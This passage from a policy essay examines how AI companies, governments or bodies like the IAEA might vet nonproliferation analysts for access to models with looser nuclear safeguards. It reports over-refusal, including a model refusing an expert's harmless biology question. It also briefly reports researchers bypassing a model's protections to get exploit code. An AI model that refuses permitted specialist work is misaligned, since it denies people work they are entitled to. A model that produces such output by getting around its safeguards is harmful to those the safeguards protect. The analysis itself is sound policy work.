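Professional biologists gained much less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Retraining can teach a classifier that a question about a blood test is harmless, but not whether a particular virologist is honest. Anthropic promised professional biologists a trusted-access tier.

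The 85% figure is easy to overrate. The company started from a near-total block, so we should expect a large cut. The figure also counts all fallbacks, not just mistaken ones, and it doesn't measure how many honest requests the newer classifier still stops.

Anthropic's other models also block some ordinary questions from specialists. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test from September, costing $4.59 in total, in which a researcher and a colleague asked several models about a technique for removing human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert in the field, gave Opus 5 75% and two of the open-weight models 85%.

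This is a very small version of the experiment that nonproliferation analysts need, with only one question and one marker. It supports the case for exempting specialists, since an expert with an innocent question got nothing from the newest model. It also makes it harder to argue that vetting gives a company control over a subject, because the expert got better answers elsewhere, one of them for five cents. bede.im adds that Claude's blocking had been erratic, and that in a single week Claude refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

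By late August, less than three months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the promised tier, an access programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then said that the company expected to open enrolment for scientists soon. The company now runs the programme as the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser protections on biology. A willing company could probably build a nuclear tier as fast, although it would have less experience to draw on.

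### How Anthropic vets security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the most detailed template. It offered a single level of access until October and now offers three, which differ in the work they allow and in who can apply.

| Level | Main work covered | Who can apply | Cap on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
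| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their work. Organisations must also attest that staff log in with more than a password and that, at least every seven days, they replace the keys their software uses to reach Claude. From December 15 the login rules get stricter, and long-lived keys no longer qualify. For Red Team Access, Anthropic adds background checks, company accounts, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access requires centrally managed devices as well. Applicants must also show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what work they cannot do with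 Red Team Access.

The evidence of competence required depends on the type of applicant. An in-house team must show that its organisation takes security seriously, for instance with a current certificate from an outside auditor or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also provide professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. A specialist firm may need only one piece of evidence, such as recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can supply further evidence, such as a recent client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with somebody else, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

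In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Testers and intruders use the same tools, and this approval distinguishes them.

At every level of approved access, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. By default, its staff review conversations that its automated systems flag. Approved organisations may use the access only for their own security, and need further permission to work for clients. The company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

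### Other company programmes

OpenAI now runs its trusted access for cybersecurity under the name Daybreak, with two levels called Blue and Red. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking code, and Red covers authorised attacks and controlled research into flaws. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users still have to turn on the looser protections, a sensible precaution because most of their work doesn't need them.

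Individuals are worse off under OpenAI's system than under Anthropic's. They can apply for Blue but not for Red, and Blue no longer reduces refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent security researcher therefore gets the same refusals from those models as the public. Anthropic includes its restricted Mythos models at every level of access, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can at least use the company's strongest model for defensive work.

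The biology programmes are closer to what nuclear analysts would need. A think tank or university could supply the affiliation and institutional purpose that OpenAI requires of biology researchers. A rule like GPT-Rosalind's, which lets eligible organisations anywhere apply, would suit a field spread over many countries. Anthropic's life-sciences programme would suit confidential work less well, because Anthropic stores conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default and the exemption it currently offers is for eligible cybersecurity customers.

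In all these programmes, the company sets the rules and makes the decisions. Toh and Jain (2026) object to this in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, from models for learning to frontier systems, with national AI safety institutes or a standards body overseeing who can use each. They concede that developers who set their own tiers are fast, but point out that nobody independent checks the result. Anthropic, for example, went from one level of cybersecurity access to three without waiting for a legislature, but outsiders who read its criteria have to trust the company to apply them evenly.

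### An illustrative nuclear tier

The following scheme is an invented illustration that adapts Anthropic's three levels to nuclear work.

The lowest level, Desk Access, would suit people who work from public sources. They could ask the AI whether a pattern of purchases fits a civilian purpose, whether published research matches what a state has declared, and what can be inferred about a supplier from trade records. Both individuals and organisations could apply.

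Verification Access would be for inspectorates, national regulators and institutes that study verification. It would also cover questions about how a state might hide the diversion of nuclear material and how inspectors could notice. These questions are more sensitive because anyone who knows what inspectors look for also knows what to avoid. Only organisations could apply, and they would have to name the team.

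Assessment Access would serve a few groups that study how public details about nuclear sites could together create a security problem. An applicant would need consent from a facility operator or regulator and would have to explain why Verification Access wasn't enough. As with Anthropic's Specialized Access, the company would probably want a government to join the review.

At every level of access, the model would still refuse to help design a weapon or to help produce or steal material for one. These refusals would do little to hinder honest users. Even a researcher studying whether a model gives out weapon designs needs the ordinary protections left on, because the study tests those protections.

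The company would then need substitutes for the evidence it accepts from security professionals. Public credit for finding a software flaw is persuasive because somebody else has confirmed the flaw. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a published finding that a government or international body later acted on. The NTI and C4ADS project would qualify easily. But such confirmation can take years, and good analysts may never get it, so the company would also have to accept published research that other specialists cite.

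As a closer substitute for a redacted test report, applicants could submit ten or twenty requests that a model had refused, with a sentence on why each mattered. Applicants who couldn't find ten probably wouldn't need trusted access. The company would learn what applicants do in their work and would also collect evidence on blocked requests, which is missing from the debate.

Think tanks would also need a different rule on sharing results, because allowing only internal use would exclude organisations that exist to publish. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. A nuclear tier could apply the same rule to a think tank's readers.

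### How the three applicants would fare

The Washington analyst would have little trouble getting Desk Access. The think tank is a registered organisation with a website, published reports and presumably IT staff, so the company could approve it within days. Verification Access would take longer and might require the think tank to buy managed laptops and run background checks, but the analyst wouldn't need it to trace procurement networks.

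The Islamabad lecturer could apply for Desk Access as an individual, with a passport and a list of publications. Anthropic accepts a passport or national identity card from individuals in its cybersecurity programme, and its published criteria for Defense Access do not include citizenship. A nuclear tier that copied those rules would let the lecturer in, though a company might well add a nationality test for nuclear subjects. But the lecturer studies how to verify limits on nuclear material, and some of that research falls under Verification Access. The university would have to apply for that access, sign up for a business plan and attest to security controls that it may not have.

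The Vienna inspector has the best reason for access but faces the most obstacles, of which being Russian might be the smallest. An IAEA administrator would have to apply, because Anthropic accepts only one application per organisation. Seventy-five places would not be enough for a department with several hundred staff. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because states that give the IAEA information in confidence may not want an American company to store it for 30 days or the company's employees to read flagged conversations. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure, which might satisfy the agency. Until that system is available, the inspector could use the tier for published papers and trade records but not for declarations, which rules out much of the comparison that makes the job distinctive.

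The current rules therefore favour the Washington analyst over the inspector, even though the analyst can do most of a week's work with an ordinary model and refusals probably hamper the inspector most. A company could correct this by negotiating directly with the IAEA, and should do so before it opens a public application form.

### Where the comparison with cybersecurity fails

The owner of a computer system can authorise a security tester to attack it, and an AI company can ask for proof of that permission. Nuclear analysts have no exact equivalent, because nobody can authorise them to investigate a front company. Inspectors come closest, because states have agreed to inspections by treaty. For everyone else, the AI company would have to judge the person's purpose, which is much harder to document than an owner's consent.

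Qualifications are also less useful for vetting analysts than for vetting security testers, who can sit an exam that employers around the world recognise. Nonproliferation analysts come from physics, law, languages, the military and journalism, and many learned the work on the job. A master's degree from a place like the James Martin Center shows that someone studied the subject, but it is little evidence of what they want from a model ten years later. Requiring formal credentials would exclude some of the best people in the field, but if a company accepted almost any qualification, its vetting would be little more than an identity check and some reading.

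Because the field is small, many specialists know one another, and a company could expose an invented analyst with two phone calls. But relying on these connections favours people who go to the right conferences, and the Islamabad lecturer may not have two referees whom a reviewer in San Francisco recognises.

Impostors are also likely to make up a larger share of approved users in a small field. Suppose that 400 genuine analysts and 10 impostors apply, and that the company approves 95% of the analysts and 20% of the impostors. It lets in 380 analysts and 2 impostors, or one impostor for every 190 honest users. If 40,000 security professionals had applied alongside the same 10 impostors, the ratio would be one to 19,000. These figures are hypothetical, but the number of impostors depends on what they hope to gain, not on how many honest people work in the field. The company would need stricter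 checks to reach the same level of trust, with far fewer customers to pay for them. It would also need reviewers who know nuclear trade and verification, and it seems unlikely to hire many of them for a few hundred accounts.

Analysts who work alone are perhaps the hardest to accommodate. A retired inspector may write reports from home, and a doctoral student may be the only person in a department who studies the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their higher levels for organisations partly because organisations can control devices, check backgrounds and notice when a colleague behaves oddly, and a person working alone has none of these safeguards. Approval also belongs to the organisation, so an analyst who leaves the IAEA for a think tank, as people in this field do, loses access and depends on the new employer to apply. A company could let universities or professional societies sponsor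 independent analysts, but it would then rely on the sponsors' judgement of who counts as one.

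## The view that governments should decide

The main reason to let governments decide who gets a nuclear tier is that they may have information about applicants that AI companies lack. A company can check an applicant's passport and phone a referee, but it can't find out, as an intelligence service might, whether the applicant's university secretly buys equipment for a weapons laboratory. A lecturer with a real post and a long list of publications could still be passing answers to a smuggling network, and any evidence of that would probably be in visa files, customs records and intercepted messages that no company sees.

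Governments also know which nuclear information is secret. US law defines Restricted Data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material for energy, except what the government has declassified. A company can't always tell whether an answer contains Restricted Data. The NNSA withheld some of what it knew even when it helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier.

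Another argument for government control is that the government would be held responsible. The United States has promised in the nonproliferation treaty not to help countries without nuclear weapons acquire them, and no AI company has signed a similar commitment. If an access tier helped a weapons programme, other governments would complain to the US government. AI companies accept part of this argument. In June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to a government order but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

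The United States also wouldn't need to invent a new power. It already controls how Americans share nuclear know-how with foreigners.

### What Part 810 covers

Part 810 governs American involvement in producing special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) outside the United States. It applies to everyone under US jurisdiction, including companies and universities, whether they act at home or abroad. The Department of Energy runs it through the NNSA and needs the State Department's agreement for each authorisation. It must also consult the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

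The definitions are broad. In CustomsMobile's May 2025 copy of the rule, "assistance" includes instruction, training, working knowledge, consulting and anything else the Secretary of Energy decides to add. "Technical data" includes manuals, formulae, algorithms and computer codes that could affect the production of special nuclear material, even indirectly. Both count as technology only if they are needed to develop, produce or use a plant or specially designed equipment for one of the listed activities. Those activities cover most of the nuclear fuel cycle, from converting uranium to running reactors and reprocessing used fuel, but not mining.

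Some sharing has a general authorisation, so nobody has to apply, but the person sharing has to report it within 30 days of starting. This covers most civilian nuclear work with the countries in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810*, which lists Argentina, Japan and Kazakhstan, among others, but not Pakistan or Russia. The Secretary of Energy cleared the Philippines and Singapore for the list in a determination published in the Federal Register (2025), and the Department of Energy added Thailand this June.

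To share technology with any other country, a provider must apply for and receive a specific authorisation. Even sharing with a close ally requires one if the technology is in the most sensitive areas, chiefly uranium enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and fuel that contains plutonium. Neither kind of authorisation covers help that the provider knows, or has reason to know, is meant for a nuclear explosive.

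Sharing nuclear technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as what lawyers call a deemed export. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of someone describing reactor technology to a Chinese citizen there, which the law treats as an export to China. The rule does not restrict what people tell permanent US residents or refugees, because they don't count as foreign nationals. An Iranian citizen with permanent residence in France does count, and the rule treats them as Iranian, although the department considers such cases individually.

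Part 810's most important exemption for nonproliferation analysts covers public information, public technology and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. Most analysts work from published sources, so the regulation might seem not to affect them.

### Could a model's answer be an export?

Suppose the Islamabad lecturer gives a model a dozen reports about a foreign fuel plant and asks what they imply about how it operates. The reports are all public, but the answer is new, and only the lecturer sees it.

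The Department of Energy has considered a similar case, in which a company wanted to give seminars to a foreign customer using information already available in a regulator's databases. The department replied that the rule did not cover the published information, but might cover an interpretation or analysis of it that was not itself public. A model's private answer to a technical question closely fits that description, so the rule might cover it too.

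There are good arguments on the other side. Explaining why a set of purchases looks suspicious doesn't teach anyone how to run a plant, so the explanation may not count as technology. Public technology also includes anything prepared for publication, which could help an analyst who is drafting a paper. The department's guidance exempts university research even when a foreign company is a partner, as long as the partner can't withhold the results. The lecturer, who writes for journals, is therefore in a better position than a consultant who writes for a single client. But the exemption is for the results of research, and it is less clear that it covers help a researcher receives along the way.

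Lawyers have paid more attention to AI and deemed exports since June, though not to how Part 810 applies to a model's answers. Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company could export a controlled model to its own foreign employees through internal tools, software agents and automated links, as well as through direct logins. The note covers access to a model that the Commerce Department had restricted. It doesn't discuss the content of answers, to which Part 810 would apply whichever model produced them.

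Most of what analysts ask probably falls outside Part 810. The legal risk is in giving foreign nationals unpublished technical interpretation, especially about enrichment and reprocessing, where even a British or Japanese analyst might need a specific authorisation. Public chatbots already answer questions from unidentified foreigners, so a very broad reading of Part 810 would make every American AI company an exporter, which is a reason to expect a narrower reading. A trusted-access tier could increase a company's legal exposure, because a company that has checked a user's passport can't claim that it didn't know the user's nationality.

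A company could settle much of this by asking the Department of Energy, which normally gives advice within 30 days, although only a written interpretation from its General Counsel is binding. A company planning a nuclear tier could submit fifty sample questions and answers and ask which users may receive each one. It should do so before admitting its first foreign user, since a wilful violation can lead to prison. Even supporters of company vetting therefore need the government to explain what the rules allow.

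### The June 2026 directive

No one has said publicly that Part 810 has ever stopped a chatbot from answering a question. A different export control shut down two models this summer, and that shutdown is the best evidence of what can happen when a government limits access by nationality.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same day it released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser protections, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's protections and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

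Anthropic received the directive to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing organisations could still use an earlier experimental version of Mythos.

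Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow flaw would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard were applied generally. It later found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had not published the order or its reasons, so it was hard for others to defend the decision on its merits.

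The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the Commerce Department had most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department tell a company, in a private letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one so broad. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

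Some people suspected the order had another motive. The Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and DW called the order a major escalation of their dispute. Just Security reported the speculation without endorsing it, and pointed out that the Commerce Department could end it by explaining what the threat was and whether other companies' models posed the same threat.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government worked on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future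 models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the controls. He also said the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

Citizenship had little to do with the original problem. The technique would have worked for anyone who typed the right prompt, and the fix was a classifier that applied to everyone. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, any American criminal could have kept using the flaw, while the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's protections, would have lost access. Officials may have wanted a quick stop while they investigated, and export law let them restrict foreign nationals' access the same day.

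An AI company can screen users by nationality when there are few of them. Anthropic failed to do so because Fable was a mass-market product. A nuclear tier might have a few hundred users, all of whom would already have shown identification, and the company could sort them by passport in an afternoon. The more relevant problem is that a nationality rule is crude even when a company can enforce it. As Anthropic described it, the order made no allowance for a person's job, employer or country, so it treated a Canadian regulator and a Russian intelligence officer alike.

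### Joint review by companies and the government

Anthropic already reviews applications for Specialized Access, its top cybersecurity level, with the US government. The government also helped set up Anthropic's programme for life scientists. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit international partners. Anthropic opened applications for the model to security teams in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), and the published criteria include no limit to US organisations.

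Anthropic has not explained how the joint reviews work, including which agency takes part, whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise, whether they see individual names, and whether a rejected applicant can learn who objected. A think tank that criticises the Department of Energy would want to know these details, though an organisation that tests power grids may not care much.

Officials understand the models better than one might expect. In earlier joint testing, Anthropic gave US and British government experts versions of its models without protections, along with details of how the protections worked and its classifiers' scores. When the June controls ended, the company promised earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The NNSA could use this kind of access to see what a nuclear tier would unlock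 before anyone joined it.

A sensible division of work would have the company check each applicant's identity, employment and computer security, and the government say only whether it knows of a reason to refuse them. In the illustrative scheme described earlier, Desk Access, for people working from public sources, wouldn't need the government check. The government could raise objections to applicants for Verification Access, which covers how inspectors detect cheating, and share the full decision with the company on Assessment Access, which is for a few groups studying the security of particular sites.

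Much would depend on what happened when the government didn't reply. Part 810 has two precedents. In a radiological emergency, an American company may help a foreign plant if the Department of Energy hasn't objected within 48 hours of receiving notice. For routine safety advice to reactors in countries not on the list, the department aims to answer within 45 days, but the company must wait for approval however long it takes. Verification Access should follow the emergency model with a longer deadline, perhaps 30 days, because otherwise a backlog would keep applicants out without anyone having to give a reason. Waiting is more reasonable for Assessment Access, where there would be few applicants and a mistake could expose a real site.

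### How a government would treat the three applicants

The Washington analyst would have the least trouble. Part 810 doesn't restrict what US citizens tell one another inside the country, and the government could run a background check fairly easily. But if the think tank kept the model's unpublished analysis of enrichment technology in a shared folder and a visiting fellow from Pakistan read it, the think tank might have made a deemed export.

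The Islamabad lecturer might need a specific authorisation for some answers. In deciding whether to grant it, the Secretary of Energy has to consider whether the country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, belongs to the nonproliferation treaty and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Pakistan does badly on all three. Two other criteria might help the lecturer. One is how much the technology would add to what the country already has, and Pakistan already has nuclear weapons. The other is whether similar help is available elsewhere, and the lecturer could download an open-weight model.

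Almost none of these criteria concern the lecturer as a person, so an honest academic and a smuggler in the same city would be assessed in nearly the same way. One criterion does concern the recipient, but it makes matters worse, because the Secretary considers whether the recipient's own government has authorised them to receive the technology. The State Department may also have to obtain assurances from that government, and the Department of Energy advises applicants to have the foreign recipient follow up on those assurances. A lecturer who had criticised Pakistan's nuclear policy would therefore need help from the government they had criticised.

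An individual check by an intelligence service would be much fairer, and only a government can do one. It could get the lecturer admitted where a nervous company would have refused. But American officials have little reason to spend time clearing a foreign academic, and if they wrongly suspected the lecturer, they would probably keep the evidence secret, leaving no chance to correct it.

Part 810 is surprisingly favorable to the Vienna inspector. Appendix A lists the IAEA alongside countries. eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, the text in force this June, also covers activities carried out by full-time IAEA employees of any nationality, and by people whose work for the agency the State Department or the Department of Energy has approved. Read strictly, that clause doesn't cover what an American company does for inspectors. But the Department of Energy also applies it to US plants that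 host approved IAEA delegations, so the department might well extend it to an AI company.

The general authorisations, however, exclude enrichment and reprocessing, the subjects on which inspectors most need good answers. The company would therefore have to apply for a specific authorisation to serve the agency, and the government should want to grant it.

The June directive would have cut off the same inspector, along with every other non-American on the IAEA's staff. Two US departments, both citing national security, would have given opposite answers about one person. The Department of Energy's answer is better because it depends on the inspector's job. It also suggests that the United States should clear the IAEA as an institution and let the agency choose which staff get access. The agency also inspects American facilities, under a 1980 agreement, so US officials shouldn't be able to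 decide which individual inspectors get the best tools.

### Favouritism, critics and delay

Anthropic and the government reopened or expanded access to Mythos twice this year, in June and September, and both times American organisations came first. There may have been an innocent reason, since officials can check an American company faster than a foreign one, but foreign analysts still had to wait longer. This delay would be particularly harmful in nonproliferation, because a procurement network usually runs through several countries and the person best placed to recognise a front company is often a local.

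A government could also use vetting against its critics. An official who disliked a report by the Federation of American Scientists could leave the group's application unanswered. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with an AI access programme. But if the government can issue an unpublished order against a company it is openly quarrelling with, a small think tank has reason to worry about its application. The government could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria and allowing appeals to someone outside the office that made the decision. If the evidence was classified, a reviewer with a security clearance could read it on the applicant's behalf. It would also help if officials could object to applicants but did not have to approve them, because they would then have to act to keep a critic out.

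Delay is the most predictable drawback. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government have no deadline, and foreign governments can take as long as they like to give assurances. The Department of Energy is automating more of its online licensing system for Part 810, which may help with paperwork but won't speed up replies from foreign governments such as Pakistan's. A month's wait is tolerable for an analyst joining a tier for several years, but not for one who needs help with a shipment already at a port, so analysts need approval before an urgent question comes up.

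Officials can cut off access faster than they restore it. The June order took effect on the day it arrived, but the first American organisations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. For a nuclear tier, the government could agree in advance to suspend individual accounts where possible and to give inspectorates notice before a wider shutdown. It would presumably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it would decide what counted as one.

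The view that governments should decide leaves open which government. Japan's nuclear regulator and intelligence services might fully trust an analyst in Tokyo, whom they know far better than Washington does. But if the analyst asked an American model about enrichment, and the answer contained unpublished information that counted as technology, the company would still need permission from the US Secretary of Energy to provide it.

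## The view that an international or professional body should issue credentials

If an international body issued the credential, an AI company would not have to choose between governments. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021) puts the agency's staff at about 2,560 people from more than 125 countries. The agency already decides which of them may read information that states give it in confidence, some of which is more sensitive than anything a nuclear access tier would unlock. If the IAEA trusts a Russian citizen with another country's declarations, an AI company has little to gain from investigating that person's nationality or politics itself.

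Specialists would also be better at vetting, since a body run by people from the field might know both the applicant and the referees. It would need to check each analyst only once, and several companies could share the cost.

Nobody appears to have proposed such a credential for access to AI, so the case for it rests on institutions that exist for other purposes. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes taxing AI products worldwide according to how much they add to the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Companies could offset the tax by helping to prevent proliferation, and a club of responsible developers would get trade benefits. But Pan and Cheng leave access controls to the developers, who know their models best. The VCDNP recommends regular off-the-record meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, which would help the two groups get to know each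 other but wouldn't give anyone access to AI. Wybitul's plan accepts certificates from outside bodies, though its worked example is in biology.

### What an IAEA appointment shows

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, a 2025 vacancy notice, states that serious candidates may face reference and background checks. A similar IAEA notice requires new inspectors to complete an introductory course on the nuclear fuel cycle and the agency's role. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations*, an early version of its staff rules, describes employees as international civil servants whose responsibilities are "not national but exclusively international".

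The agency's staff work under confidentiality rules. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the main texts in its briefing book on the nonproliferation treaty. INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for the inspection agreements that the treaty requires, forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that specific information may go to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their official duties. The Additional Protocol, a later agreement in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, adds a "stringent regime" for confidential information, including conditions of employment and procedures for breaches.

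An appointment therefore shows that the agency hired someone and bound them to secrecy, but it is weaker evidence that they are honest. The notice says only that candidates "may" face background checks, and the agency can't search a country's intelligence files to do them. In 2021 Iran complained that the agency's confidential information had been leaked or accessed without authorisation for two decades. Iran was in dispute with the inspectors, but a company should still ask how the agency deals with breaches before relying on its word.

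Employment alone is also too broad a test, because the IAEA employs people in management and technical cooperation who have no use for a nuclear tier. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a more precise test. Under the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a formal description of each post specifies how much confidential information, if any, the job requires. An AI company could similarly ask the IAEA to vouch for people in particular posts.

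### Why companies should ignore designation

IAEA inspectors must be designated for a country before they can work there. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency's Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If the state objects, then or at any later time, the agency must propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The Additional Protocol is stricter with states, since anyone they haven't rejected within three months counts as designated.

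Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of critical teaching slides, sums up the arrangement as "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". That is a fair complaint about site visits, but an inspector whom a country refuses doesn't lose their job. Under the IAEA's rules for inspectors, designation means assignment to particular tasks, not recruitment or appointment. If one country refuses a Russian inspector, that inspector can still inspect plants in another and, if their duties require it, read the first country's file in Vienna.

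An AI company should therefore ask about an inspector's post and ignore designation. Otherwise a state under suspicion could influence who gets the best tools for examining its declarations. The three-month rule is still worth copying because, like the emergency provision in Part 810, it requires an official who objects to act.

### Access through national contacts

The IAEA also gives some outsiders access to restricted websites. Applicants to the closed parts of its Global Nuclear Safety and Security Network (GNSSN) send the administrators their name, organisation, country and reason for wanting access, according to the IAEA's *Registration instructions for obtaining access to the restricted parts of the GNSSN*. They must normally belong to a team involved in the network's activities or represent their country. IAEA staff review each request, consult the applicant's home country as needed,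 and answer within a few days.

A second site, the Nuclear Security Information Portal, has a narrower membership. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), it is open to government officials from member states and to relevant international organisations. Administrators check each person's profile and reason for joining, and the managers of particular groups then decide who may join those groups.

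One of these groups uses the Incident and Trafficking Database, in which states have recorded thefts, losses and illegal sales of nuclear and other radioactive material since 1995. A government that wants to join nominates a point of contact through official channels and must make sure this person is cleared for classified information. The contact can then admit colleagues from other agencies and is responsible for revoking their access when their duties change. Each country can have up to five users, including the contact and any deputy. Users log in with a password and a second code. The data is for states' official use only, and international organisations get a reduced version without the fuller narrative. Even with these controls, the IAEA keeps documents it classes as confidential out of the restricted area.

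A login of this kind shows that a government considers someone an official with a need to know. The IAEA does not investigate the user's honesty, and the login is not evidence of skill at analysis. Think tanks are not eligible for one, so the people who traced procurement networks for NTI and C4ADS would see only the aggregate statistics the agency publishes each year.

Still, the database is the best working model for a shared credential. The central body runs the system and sets the limits, while somebody who knows the users decides which of them to admit. The arrangement has also attracted governments that agree on little else. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 145 participating states. Only 34 of them reported incidents in 2025, which is a warning for anyone who expects national contacts to volunteer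 bad news about their own users. (Many of the others may have had nothing to report.)

### Exams and memberships

People outside government can get a certificate from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which trains those who protect nuclear facilities and material. Candidates take a supervised exam online or at one of more than 180 test centres, according to the WINS academy. Those who pass get a digital badge that an employer can check, and they must renew the certification after five years, according to WINS's *Nuclear Security Programme Management* page. By 2024 WINS had more than 650 certified professionals, and 79% of its participants came from developing countries. In 2016 twelve countries promised to help expand the programme, according to a report on careers in the field (WINS 2018).

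The certificate shows that somebody knew the material on the day of the exam. *Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear Security Training* describes it as an objective measurement of knowledge and adds that the IAEA's role prevents it from setting such benchmarks itself. But a motivated smuggler could also pass, so the certificate doesn't show that its holder can be trusted. The exam also tests slightly the wrong knowledge, because managing a plant's security is different from recognising a front company. An exam written for nonproliferation analysts wouldn't reach many of them quickly. The American Nuclear Society has an exam for nuclear professionals in general, and 26 people passed it this spring, according to its *New CNP exam window opens* (2026).

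The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM) is a professional society founded in 1958, with members in more than 30 countries. Its field is closer to inspectors' work. Regular members need a relevant education or a suitable period of practice, and INMM considers a degree but doesn't require one. Full-time students in a nuclear or related subject can also join, and organisations can become sustaining members for $500 a year or more.

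INMM membership shows a connection with the field but is weak evidence of a person's purpose. INMM promises members equal treatment regardless of national origin and can discipline people for harassment at its events, so it has some experience of handling complaints, though not complaints about the misuse of sensitive information. The rank of Fellow is better evidence, because a group of members has to nominate the candidate. However, it can come late in a career, when most companies would have little need for the reassurance. NTI reports that its vice president Corey Hinderstein became a Fellow after more than 20 years in the field. Younger analysts would gain more from a simpler endorsement, in which two established members sign a statement that they know the applicant's work.

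### From the issuer to the company

Suppose the IAEA agreed to issue a credential to the Vienna inspector. The scheme that follows is invented, but borrows from these precedents.

The agency and the AI company would first agree on the credential's contents, which would need to include the inspector's name and employer, the level of access the post justifies, and an expiry date. The agency would keep the personnel file in Vienna. A named contact at the agency would confirm the inspector's post, then sign the credential with a secret digital key. The company's software would check the signature against a matching public key to detect forged or altered credentials. Finally, the inspector would prove their identity to the company, set up a login that requires a second code, and receive Verification Access, the level in the illustrative tier that covers how inspectors detect cheating.

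The signature would prove who issued the credential but not how carefully the issuer checked the holder. This matters more when a company accepts several issuers, because impostors will look for the most careless one. Suppose four issuers each catch 95% of impostors and a fifth catches 60%. The average is 88%, but if every impostor applies to the fifth issuer, 40% of them get credentials. Companies would therefore have to set a common minimum standard for checks, and could test issuers by sending them a few fake applicants.

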